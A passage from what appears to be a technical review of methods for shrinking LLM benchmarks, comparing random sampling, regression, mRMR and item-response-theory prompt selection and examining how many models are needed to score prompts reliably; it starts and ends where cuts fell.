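Each x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The weights minimize the sum of the squared errors on the existing models plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, a regression with 50 weights and only 63 existing models would mostly fit the noise in the models' answers.

The table gives the average error in points for seven of the methods.

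| Recovery rule | Choice of prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Random | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Ridge regression | Random | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression | Best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| AIPW | Random | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| gp-IRT | Clustering | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| p-IRT | Clustering | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Weighted mean | Clustering | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

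With 50 random prompts, replacing the plain mean with a regression reduced the error by 1.9 points. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced it by only another 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the mean matters much more than choosing the prompts. The two latent-trait rules caught up with the regression at 100 prompts and were slightly ahead at 200.

The averages Zhang and colleagues report don't support their claim that the plain mean beats every other method if it gets twice as many prompts. The plain mean had an error of 3.3 points with 100 prompts, while the regression had an error of 2.9 with 50. With 200 prompts for the plain mean and 100 for the regression, both had an error of 2.1.

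AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, is a more cautious way to use the existing models. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's answer to a prompt from the existing models' answers to the same prompt. The estimate is then

pass rate on the set + (average prediction over the benchmark − average prediction over the set)

Suppose the new model passes 62 of 100 random prompts, and the predictions average 0.64 on those prompts and 0.66 over the whole benchmark. These prompts appear slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole, so AIPW raises the estimate to 64%. If the predictions are poor, the estimate stays close to the plain mean.

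The share of the variance that AIPW removes is at most the square of the correlation between predictions and actual answers. A correlation of 0.7 would remove 49% of the variance and so reduce the typical error by 29%, close to the 30% that Zhang and colleagues measured with 50 prompts.

These gains depend on the new models resembling the existing ones. When Zhang and colleagues chose new models that were all stronger than every existing one, the ridge regression did far worse than the plain mean.

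### Fisher information against random prompts

Two studies of the same latent-trait model came to opposite conclusions about random prompts. The model is PSN-IRT, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks*. One small neural network assigns an ability to each language model, and another assigns four numbers to each prompt: discrimination a, difficulty b, a guessing floor c and a ceiling d. The ceiling is the highest chance of a pass that even the best model can have, which allows for badly worded prompts:

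P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Zhou and colleagues compared rankings on selected prompts with a ranking from two public arenas, where people judge models' answers. The table gives Kendall's tau with the arena ranking.

| Prompts | Strong models only | Weak models included |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 random prompts | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 prompts with the highest Fisher information | 0.90 | 0.69 |

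The tau values for strong models are consistent with seven models, or 21 pairs. In that case, the Fisher set ordered 20 pairs as the arenas did (tau 0.90), and the full collection ordered 13 (tau 0.24). With weak models included, the values are consistent with ten models, or 45 pairs, of which the Fisher set ordered 38 as the arenas did and the full collection 37. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 prompts, the Fisher set matched the arenas on seven more pairs of strong models than the full collection did, but on six fewer pairs that include a weak model. The Fisher set is therefore better for comparing strong models, but about equal overall.

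PSN-IRT also reached a tau of 1.00, but in a different test. Zhou and colleagues split the held-out answers into halves, estimated the models' abilities from each half, and got the same ranking both times. A latent-trait model can produce the same ranking from both halves even if people would rank the models differently.

In July 2026, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* tested how well prompts chosen by Fisher information reproduce a different target, the ability ranking that PSN-IRT gives from all the prompts. The data covered 12 models and 29,309 prompts. The table gives Kendall's tau when PSN-IRT re-estimates the abilities from the reduced set. The random figures average two runs of 20 draws.

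| Prompts | Fisher information, best estimates | Fisher information, averaged over plausible values | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The study also ranked the models by their plain pass rate on each set. Across both ranking methods, random prompts did better than the Fisher sets in 19 of 20 comparisons, and in the other the Fisher set led by only 0.862 to 0.861. The study attributes this to the easy target, since the same fitted model produced both the full ranking and the rankings from the small sets. That explains why random prompts did well, but not why they beat the Fisher sets, which had the same target.

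The more likely cause is that the selected prompts clustered at one level of ability. The abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8, and at the top of that range 88% of the prompts had almost no Fisher information. Each prompt's four parameters were also estimated from at most 12 answers.

The two tests differ mainly in their targets. A random set reproduces the ranking of the full collection, including its faults, so in the arena test it had the same low tau as the full collection, and only a selected set could do better. In the 2026 test, the full collection's ranking was the target, so random prompts had an advantage. The 2026 test is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to reproduce a benchmark. The arena result suggests that selection can sometimes improve on a benchmark, but the evidence comes from about seven models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* could not repeat the arena test because the arenas had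 retired several of the older models.

### Selection as a regression problem

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer and colleagues found a clearer advantage for choosing prompts carefully. They treat each existing model as a data point, each prompt as a possible predictor and the full score as the quantity to predict. The evaluator then chooses n prompts and fits a formula that predicts the full score from the results on them.

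To choose the prompts, they use minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For two prompts it is

I = Σ p(x, y) ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum covers the four combinations of pass and fail, and each p is a share of the existing models. Suppose half of the models pass each prompt. If the two results agree for every model, I is 0.69. If they agree for 80% of the models, I is 0.19, and if they agree for only half, it is 0. The selection works as follows:

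1. For each prompt, estimate the mutual information between its column of passes and fails and the existing models' full scores. This is the prompt's relevance.
2. Put the most relevant prompt in the set.
3. For every other prompt, compute its redundancy, which is its average mutual information with the prompts already in the set.
4. Add the prompt with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.
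5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has n prompts.

Suppose one prompt has a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.20, and another has a relevance of 0.20 and a redundancy of 0.08. Their ratios of relevance to redundancy are 1.5 and 2.5, so the second prompt is chosen even though it is less relevant. A near-copy of a prompt already in the set will usually have high redundancy and be left out.

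For the recovery rule, Bowyer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression adds the same number of points for a pass whatever else the model passed. But passing a hard prompt may mean more if the model also passed an easier one, because the pass is less likely to be luck. Kernel ridge regression allows for this by considering every pair of prompts. A set of 50 has 1,225 pairs, too many for 30 existing models to determine one weight each, so the method works with similarities between models:

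1. For every two existing models, count the prompts in the set that both passed, add 1 and square the result. Also do this for each model with itself. The results form a table K.
2. Solve (K + λI)α = y, where y lists the full scores and I is the identity matrix. This gives one coefficient α for each existing model.
3. Count the passes that the new model shares with each existing model, add 1 and square. Multiply each result by that model's α and add them up.

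Squaring brings in the pairs of prompts, because the square of a sum contains the product of every two terms. Suppose the set has three prompts. Existing model A passes all three and has a full score of 80, while existing model B passes only the first and has a full score of 30. The table K has 16 for A with itself and 4 elsewhere. With λ = 1, the coefficients are 4.06 for A and 2.75 for B. A new model that passes the first two prompts shares two passes with A and one with B, so its estimated score is 4.06 × 9 + 2.75 × 4 = 47.5. If it had passed the last two instead, the estimate would be 39.3.

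Bowyer and colleagues used results from 448 models on seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks and from 79 to 83 models on six HELM Lite benchmarks. They treated 15, 30 or 50 models from across the range of full scores as the existing models, tested on the rest, and repeated this for five random splits. With 30 existing models and 5% of the prompts, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had lower errors and higher rank correlations than every other method they compared. It also did best with 10% of the prompts, and the next table gives those results for the Open LLM Leaderboard, with errors in points.

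| Choice of prompts | Recovery rule | MAE | RMSE | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 1.54 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| mRMR | Ridge | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Kernel ridge | 1.86 | 2.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 1.93 | 2.48 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Clusters of fitted parameters | gp-IRT | 1.85 | 2.35 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
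| Random | AIPW | 2.38 | 3.02 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Random | Plain mean | 2.80 | 3.54 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Clusters of past answers | Weighted mean | 3.77 | 4.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The best method had a 45% lower average error than random sampling. It ordered about 92% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88% for random prompts. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since Bowyer and colleagues chose the settings of their mutual-information estimate using the results of these same experiments.

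For rankings, the choice of prompts mattered more than the recovery rule. On the mRMR sets, ranking models by pass rate gave a tau of 0.82, the same as kernel ridge regression. Ranking by pass rate on the best of the 10,000 random sets gave 0.76. This qualifies the finding of Zhang and colleagues, who measured only errors in scores. Because mRMR favours prompts of medium difficulty, the regression is still needed to estimate the full score from the pass rate on its sets.

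mRMR loses its lead when there are too few existing models. With 15, gp-IRT had the lowest errors, although its rankings were worse. Many prompts happen to split 15 models neatly by strength, and mRMR can't tell them from the prompts that would also do so in a larger pool. Clustering spreads the set over all kinds of prompts, so it depends less on picking out the best ones. The advantage of kernel ridge regression also shrank as the set grew larger relative to the number of existing models.

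Results were less clear for answers with partial credit. On two collections of document summaries, mRMR did not consistently beat the best of 10,000 random sets. In a test on programming tasks, Bowyer and colleagues used one attempt per task to predict success with up to 64 attempts. With sets of 10% and 15% of the tasks, a regression on prompts from clusters of past answers worked best, perhaps because a task that is moderately difficult with one attempt is easy with 64.

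### Selecting by the text of the prompts

If no model has run the benchmark yet, an evaluator can still select prompts by their wording. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, tested whether removing similar prompts preserves the ranking of 66 models on four benchmarks. Their method has three steps:

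1. Use a text encoder to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Connect any two prompts that are closer than a threshold. At the recommended setting, this connects roughly the closest 20% of pairs.
3. Find the largest set of prompts in which no two are connected, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.

They compared the recommended version with 1,000 random sets of the same size.

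| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rho, selected | Rho, random | MAE, selected | MAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Carefully chosen prompts ranked models about as well as random ones, but produced larger errors in the scores. Kjorvezir and colleagues ran 2,558 versions of the selection method, varying the encoder, distance measure, threshold and algorithm. The median version ranked the models worse than about 84% of random sets of the same size.

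One reason is that similar wording does little to predict which models will pass. For each prompt that the method dropped, Kjorvezir and colleagues found the most similar prompt that it kept, and checked how often a model got the same result on both. On MMLU-Pro, the results agreed 64.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for pairs that shared only a category and a level of difficulty. Dropping a similar prompt therefore removes little of the redundancy that mRMR measures.

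The method also changes the mix of subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the share of mathematics prompts fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, and the share of biology prompts rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. This change helps an evaluator who wants balanced coverage without labelling the prompts, but it moves the pass rates away from the scores on the full benchmark.

For comparison, Kjorvezir and colleagues tested methods that use past answers. They split the 66 models in half 20 times, treating one half as existing models and the other as new ones. At the recommended setting, prompt sets chosen by clustering past answers had an average rho of 0.971, compared with 0.979 for text similarity and 0.983 for random prompts. Past answers helped only at the highest level of compression, about 11 prompts per set, where rho was 0.856 for clusters of past answers, 0.845 for random prompts and 0.833 for text similarity. This lead came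 mainly from GPQA and varied a lot between splits.

A 2PL did better at estimating scores. On held-out models, its average error was at most 3 points with 7.7% of the prompts and at most 2 points with 20.9%. For a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, random samples of those sizes would have errors of about 3.9 and 2.2 points, by a rough calculation. The 2PL's advantage is clear for the smaller set and slight for the larger one.

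### When selection pays

Careful selection helps most when the set is very small. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared four selection methods with random sampling, using up to 300 existing models. They measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which a small set ranks at least 80% of model pairs correctly. On MMLU-Pro, ten prompts chosen by clustering past answers were enough for gaps of about 4 points, while ten random prompts were not. But no set of ten prompts ranked models 2 points apart correctly more than 65% of the time.

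Reliable comparisons of similar models often took 250 prompts, and at that size random sampling was competitive. With 500 random prompts, models 2 points apart were ranked correctly more than 90% of the time. Adaptive testing similarly lost its lead over random prompts on the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Small sets are therefore least useful for comparing similar models, which developers often need to do. Yauney and colleagues found that with 25 prompts, 51% of the comparisons among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were too close to be reliable.

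Selection also helps when a benchmark has many trivial prompts. Suppose every existing model passes 700 of 1,000 prompts, and a new model would pass those and half of the other 300, for a full score of 85%. With 100 random prompts, the standard error is 3.4 points, since about 70 of the answers are passes that the evaluator could have predicted. Drawing all 100 at random from the other 300, and counting the 700 as passes, reduces it to 1.2 points. Random sampling would need about 460 prompts to match that. However, a new model might fail some of the 700 prompts, and the evaluator would miss those failures. Running a few of the 700 as a check would take little extra work.

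The evaluator also needs enough existing models to find the useful prompts. In tests by Bowyer and colleagues, 30 models spread over the whole range of scores were enough for mRMR to lead on pass-or-fail benchmarks, but 15 were not.

Estimating scores from selected prompts also requires a suitable way to calculate them. In both large comparisons, taking a weighted mean over prompts chosen from clusters of past answers gave larger errors than a plain random sample, at 4.9 against 4.8 points for Zhang and colleagues and 3.8 against 2.8 for Bowyer and colleagues. Kernel ridge regression on the same clustered prompts greatly improved the estimates. An evaluator who has results from existing models but doesn't want to build a selection procedure can fit a regression to random prompts, which gave most of the available gain in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

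## How many existing models are needed to score prompts reliably?

With 30 existing models, estimates of a prompt's discrimination are very rough. About 100 varied models are enough to sort prompts into broad bands, but picking out the few best prompts probably takes several hundred models. A handful of models can still help an evaluator decide how large a random set of prompts should be, because that calculation doesn't use scores for individual prompts.

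### Few models and many prompts

When 40 language models each answer 2,000 prompts, they produce 80,000 answers, as many as 2,000 students taking a 40-question exam. But the exam has 2,000 answers to each question, while the models give only 40 to each prompt. Their answers therefore measure the models' abilities precisely but the prompts' properties poorly, and adding prompts doesn't make the measurements of each prompt more precise.

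Suppose the models' abilities are already known and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt of average difficulty, the standard error of the discrimination *a* is roughly as follows.

| Existing models | Standard error, true a = 1 | Standard error, true a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With 25 models, the gap between these two prompts is about as large as its standard error, so the less discriminative prompt will often appear to be the more discriminative one. Quadrupling the number of models halves the standard error. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found the same relationship in simulations with 100 to 1,000 models.

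The table also assumes that the models are independent, but many are versions of one another. If 100 models come from 20 families of five, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability, the pool provides as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent models. A leaderboard with thousands of fine-tuned copies may therefore provide less information about its prompts than its size suggests.

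### Prompts that split the models perfectly

Small pools also produce more prompts that perfectly separate the stronger models from the weaker ones. For these prompts, the fitted *a* grows without limit unless a prior constrains it. Suppose five models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the top three pass. With the difficulty fixed at −0.5, the second column shows the probability of exactly these results for each value of *a*.

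| a | Probability of the five answers | Weight from the prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probability keeps rising with *a*. The third column multiplies it by a log-normal prior, which assumes that the logarithm of *a* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The product peaks at about *a* = 2.2. Spagliardi and colleagues used this prior, under which values of *a* from about 0.14 to 7.1 are plausible, and a similar bell curve for difficulty.

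With so few answers, the estimate depends largely on the prior. Halving the width of the prior's bell curve lowers the estimate in the example from 2.2 to 1.3.

Perfect splits are common on hard benchmarks. If only one of 29 models passes a prompt, the split is perfect whenever that model is the strongest, which would happen one time in 29 even if the pass were a lucky guess. Pools with clustered abilities also produce perfect splits. Suppose ten models have ability −1.5, ten have ability 1.5, and a prompt has difficulty 0 and *a* = 2. Each weaker model fails 95% of the time and each stronger model passes 95% of the time, so the prompt splits the pool exactly at its difficulty about 38% of the time. If the 20 abilities followed a bell curve instead, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

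In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted a 2PL, without a prior, to the answers of 29 language models on 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On average, about five models (17%) answered each question correctly. Between 14% and 26% of the questions had a discrimination above 5, depending on the random starting values, and Sharma and colleagues capped these values at 5.

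A question at the discrimination cap has a peak Fisher information of 6.25, compared with 0.56 for a question with the median discrimination of 1.49. A cap of 10 would have raised the peak at the cap to 25. An evaluator who chose prompts by information from this fit would mostly pick questions whose scores were set by the cap. The median difficulty and the ability at which the test is most informative also shifted between random starts, although the top-ranked models and the order of subjects by difficulty stayed the same.

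Sharma and colleagues tested whether the exam's eight subjects measure separate abilities, using simulation to judge what data from 29 models could show. They generated data sets of the same size in which each model had a single ability across all subjects, then computed the same statistics on them. In the real data, the lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability was 0.81. The simulated average was 0.82, so the real value is little evidence of separate abilities. However, the median rank correlation between the models' accuracies in two subjects was 0.43 in the real data and 0.68 on average in the simulations, so rankings do vary somewhat by subject. The simulations reused the capped estimates, so they contain some of the same errors.

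### Which results survive a small pool

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the fitting methods themselves. They took prompt parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three latent-trait models, and checked whether four estimation tools could recover the truth. The tools were:

- marginal maximum likelihood
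- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- the neural network method PSN-IRT

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable prompt scores and model rankings when the pool of models was small or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. In real pools, abilities are often skewed or clustered. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites Jiang and colleagues for the finding that 30 models are too few to recover prompt parameters well. It also follows their advice to simulate answers from the fitted statistical model and check whether refitting recovers the same values.

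*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports the same difficulties. The standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on four of six real benchmarks, even with 2,211 models. Those four had between 1,192 and 12,032 prompts. A popular variational program, py-irt, was much less accurate than the other methods on simulated data. The comparison comes from developers of a rival method, but it matches what Jiang and colleagues found. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their safety benchmarks with py-irt, so their discrimination estimates may contain more error than the number of models alone would cause.

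Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a different sign of trouble when they added a ceiling to the three-parameter model. The larger model includes the smaller one as a special case, so it should fit at least as well. On several benchmarks it fitted worse, which means the program had not found the best solution. It was estimating up to about 5,000 numbers from the answers of about 170 language models.

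With few models, predicted total scores should be more reliable than prompt scores. Suppose a prompt's true discrimination is 1.5 and the estimate is 3. For a model 0.3 units above the prompt's difficulty, the predicted chance of a pass rises only from 61% to 71%, and such errors partly cancel over many prompts. But the prompt's estimated peak Fisher information is four times too high, and a method that selects prompts with the highest values will favor these overestimates. Plain pass rates are also fairly stable, with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points per prompt for 30 models.

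### Checking one half of the models against the other

A split-half check measures how stable the prompt scores are without requiring their true values. The evaluator divides the existing models into two groups, scores the prompts separately with each group, and compares the two sets of scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this ten times on each of two safety benchmarks. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half of their models and measured how much of it remained in the other half.

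| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination came from which models happened to be in the first half. Even with priors, the top prompts lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination. Peak information is proportional to *a*², so a prompt that keeps 68% of its discrimination keeps only about 46% of its peak information.

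The improvement from priors is partly mechanical, because a prior pulls extreme values towards the centre in both halves. This brings the two estimates closer together even if the same prompts come out on top. A high retention rate also means little if ordinary prompts score almost as high. If the average prompt has a discrimination of 1 and the top 25 have 4, a top 25 chosen by luck would still keep 25% of its discrimination. Comparing the order of all the prompts avoids both problems.

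*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* makes that comparison for 102 models, split into halves of 51. The discriminations from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.61. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, predicts the correlation between two pools that are each k times as large:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.61 for 51 models, it gives the following rough estimates.

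| Models in each pool | Expected correlation between the two pools |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 |
| 51 | 0.61 |
| 102 | 0.76 |
| 130 | 0.80 |
| 290 | 0.90 |

The formula assumes that the additional models are as varied as the first ones. Reliability would improve more slowly if the added models were fine-tuned copies of models already in the pool.

The study describes a correlation of 0.61 as strong, but whether it is high enough depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 61% of the prompts in the top third for one pool of models are also in the top third for the other, but only about 32% of the top 5% are in the other's top 5%. Scores from 50 models can therefore be used to sort prompts into three broad bands for stratified sampling, but a list of the top 5% would mostly change with another pool.

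### What repeated runs buy

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same commercial endpoints more than once. The typical endpoint's results changed on 2.8% of the prompts in Do-Not-Answer, which was graded by a stable classifier, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the grader compares texts and applies a cutoff.

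If a model passes a prompt with probability q, two runs give different results with probability 2q(1 − q). Half the rate of disagreement therefore estimates q(1 − q), the error due to chance. This estimate is 0.014 for Do-Not-Answer and 0.125 for TruthfulQA.

Averaging K runs reduces only the chance part:

expected squared gap = (q − P)² + q(1 − q) / K

Suppose a model's true chance of success on a prompt is 0.7 and the predicted chance P is 0.8. The squared difference between the two is 0.01. The expected squared difference between P and the observed success rate is larger: 0.22 with one run, 0.05 with five and 0.02 with 20.

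Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more models when each model's answers change little between runs. Suppose the answers to a prompt vary around the fitted curve with a variance of 0.17. On a benchmark like Do-Not-Answer, 0.156 of this variance comes from lasting differences between models, such as gaps in knowledge, so running each model five times would improve the prompt scores about as much as adding 7% more models. On a benchmark like TruthfulQA, only 0.045 comes from lasting differences, so five runs would improve the scores about as much as having 2.4 times as many models. In both cases, five times as many independent models would help more than five runs, if that many existed. When the grader causes most of the variation, fixing it takes fewer resources than adding runs or models.

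*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses repeated runs by fitting the Rasch model to the number of times each language model passes a prompt. For multiple-choice prompts, an evaluator can sometimes record the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* simulated adding models to a set of 100 with pass-or-fail answers. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of the prompt parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with pass-or-fail answers. The simulations assumed that the probabilities were less noisy than the pass-or-fail answers and had the same average. On real MMLU data, the average probability of the correct option was lower than the accuracy, so mixing the two kinds of data shifted the ability estimates.

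### Seven models and a random set

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, avoid scoring prompts altogether. They use past answers only to decide how many prompts to run:

1. Collect full results from a few existing models, seven in the main experiment.
2. For each candidate size, draw 10,000 random sets.
3. For each set, find the largest gap between any model's pass rate on the set and its full score.
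4. Take the 95th percentile of these largest gaps.
5. Stop at the first size where the latest increase lowered that figure by less than 1 point.
6. Draw one random set of that size and keep it for every later model.

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | 95th percentile of the largest gap | Average error, chosen set | Average error, 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 250 of 541 | 4.5 points | 1.0 | about 1.4–1.5 |
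| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 2.3 points | 0.4 | about 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 4.1 points | 1.4 | about 1.5–1.6 |

The chosen sets happened to have lower error than average, so the last column better indicates the error another evaluator should expect. For MMLU-Pro, the method kept 1,500 of 12,032 questions, with an average error of 0.6 points on the chosen set.

The prompt sets also worked on models outside the calibration pool. For four larger or compressed models, the average error was 0.7 points on MMLU, 1.6 on GSM8K and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. For three models compressed to run on laptop chips, the average error was 0.8 points on MMLU and GSM8K but 3.6 on IFEval, where the estimate for one model was off by 8.2 points.

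Das and colleagues recalculated the set size with every combination of three to six of the seven models. The size never changed for MMLU or GSM8K, and it changed for only 11 of the 98 combinations for IFEval. A few models are enough to choose the size because the error of a random set depends mainly on p(1 − p), which varies little over a wide range of pass rates p. The ordinary formula for a random sample doesn't use existing models, and it predicts an average error of 0.9 points on 1,500 prompts for a model that passes 68% of MMLU.

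The stopping rule also doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy. Candidate sizes rose in steps of 50 prompts for IFEval and 500 for MMLU. A smaller step improves accuracy less, so the rule can stop sooner. An evaluator who needs errors below 2 points should set that target directly.

Das and colleagues report an average error of 0.4 points on MMLU using seven existing models, compared with 5.3 points for tinyBenchmarks, which used about 296. But their set had 1,500 prompts and the tinyBenchmarks set had 100, so much of the difference comes from size. The comparison shows that a larger random set is workable when few past results exist, but not that random prompts are better when the sets are the same size.

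### A procedure for checking prompt scores

An evaluator can test the scores before building a set from them, at little cost beyond computing time:

1. Remove prompts with the same result for every model, and group the models into families that share a base model or developer. The number of families is a more cautious measure of the pool than the number of models.
2. Fit the latent-trait model with priors on discrimination and difficulty, from several random starts. If the prompts' order changes between starts, or a more flexible model fits worse than a simpler one, fix the fitting procedure before going further.
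3. Divide the families at random into two halves, score the prompts in each half, and repeat at least ten times. Keeping families together prevents two near-copies from making the halves agree. Record the rank correlation between the scores and the share of each band's prompts that stay in the same band.
4. Simulate the best case, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) does. Use the fitted model to compute every pass probability, draw a new table of passes and fails from them, and refit. Rescale the new estimates to the same mean and standard deviation as the originals, then compare. Poor agreement means that the pool is too small even if the latent-trait model is exactly right.
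5. Rerun a few models on a few hundred prompts. If results often change, check the grader first, then consider averaging several runs.
6. Match the use of the scores to their stability. As a rule of thumb, a split-half correlation of 0.8 or more supports favouring high-scoring prompts within each band, and one near 0.6 supports only three or four broad bands. Below about 0.4, it is safer to form bands from pass rates or subjects and draw at random within them.

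## Does the set still work for newer and stronger models?

A reduced set chosen from past results usually keeps working for new models that resemble the old ones. It can't distinguish much stronger models from one another, because their ability is too far above the level at which the prompts are informative.

### How a set ages

Fisher information under the 2PL is a²P(1 − P). For a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 passes with probability 0.5, so the information is 4 × 0.25, or 1.0. A model of ability 3 passes with probability σ(6) = 0.9975, so the information is 4 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. The table shows the effect on a reduced set of 25 such prompts.

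| Ability of the new model | Total information | Standard error of the ability | Chance of passing all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.2 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 94% |

A model of ability 3 and a model of ability 4 would probably both get a perfect score. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 at ability 3 would take about 630 prompts of this kind, but only about 138 prompts with discrimination a = 1. As models improve, a set made only of the most discriminative prompts will therefore stop measuring them well sooner than a set with mixed discrimination.

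A stratified random set still gives an unbiased estimate of the full score, however strong the model. If a new model passes 97% of a benchmark, 100 random prompts estimate its score with a standard error of 1.7 points. But competing models may also score 96% to 98%, so even the full benchmark hardly separates them. Estimates that depend on the old models' answers, such as the ridge regression that Zhang and colleagues tested, become unreliable for newer models.

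Old results give the least information about the prompts that could separate the strongest models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that a fitted latent-trait model assigns about the same maximum difficulty to every prompt that no existing language model passed. Suppose there are 100 such prompts and a new language model passes 40. Its estimated ability will be slightly below that shared difficulty, whether the 40 prompts were a little too hard for the old models or far beyond them.

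Specialised models cause a different problem, because prompts that are easy for most models can be hard for them. Suppose a benchmark has 800 law prompts of difficulty 0 and 200 algebra prompts of difficulty 2, and an evaluator updates the reduced set for strong models by keeping only the algebra prompts. A new model trained mainly on mathematics passes 80% of the algebra prompts and 50% of the law prompts, so its full score is 56%. Under the Rasch model, its algebra results imply an ability of about 3.4, and so a 97% pass rate on the law prompts and a full score of 93%. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* treats such patterns as systematic, since some prompts consistently favour some models.

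Published prompts can also leak into training data, and a leak distorts scores more on a small set. Suppose a model would pass 60% of a 10,000-prompt benchmark without a leak, but its training data included 50 of the 100 prompts in a public reduced set. If it passes all 50, its score on the reduced set rises to about 80%, while its score on the full benchmark rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

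There is some evidence that fitted difficulties stay stable when a few models are added, but it doesn't show that they would hold for a new generation of models. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on making mathematics problems harder, fitted difficulties for 2,000 prompts from the answers of 35 models. Adding two weaker models left the order of difficulty almost unchanged (Kendall's tau 0.997), and adding three more changed it little. But every fit included the same 35 models, so the orders were bound to agree.

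### An agent that changed over 52 days

She and Lin test this more realistically by splitting their data by date instead of at random. Their analytics agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month, and its developers keep changing its models, instructions and tools. She and Lin collected 574 runs of its 519-question benchmark over 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to choose questions and fit latent-trait models, then tested both on the 287 runs from the remaining 24 days.

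They combined three kinds of fixed set (bands of difficulty, clusters of past results and clusters of fitted parameters) with two estimators, the weighted mean and gp-IRT. Clusters of past results with gp-IRT often did best with up to 100 questions, but the order changed with larger sets, as these average errors in points show.

| How they chose the questions | 200 questions, weighted mean | 200 questions, gp-IRT | 400 questions, weighted mean | 400 questions, gp-IRT |
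|---|---|---|---|---|
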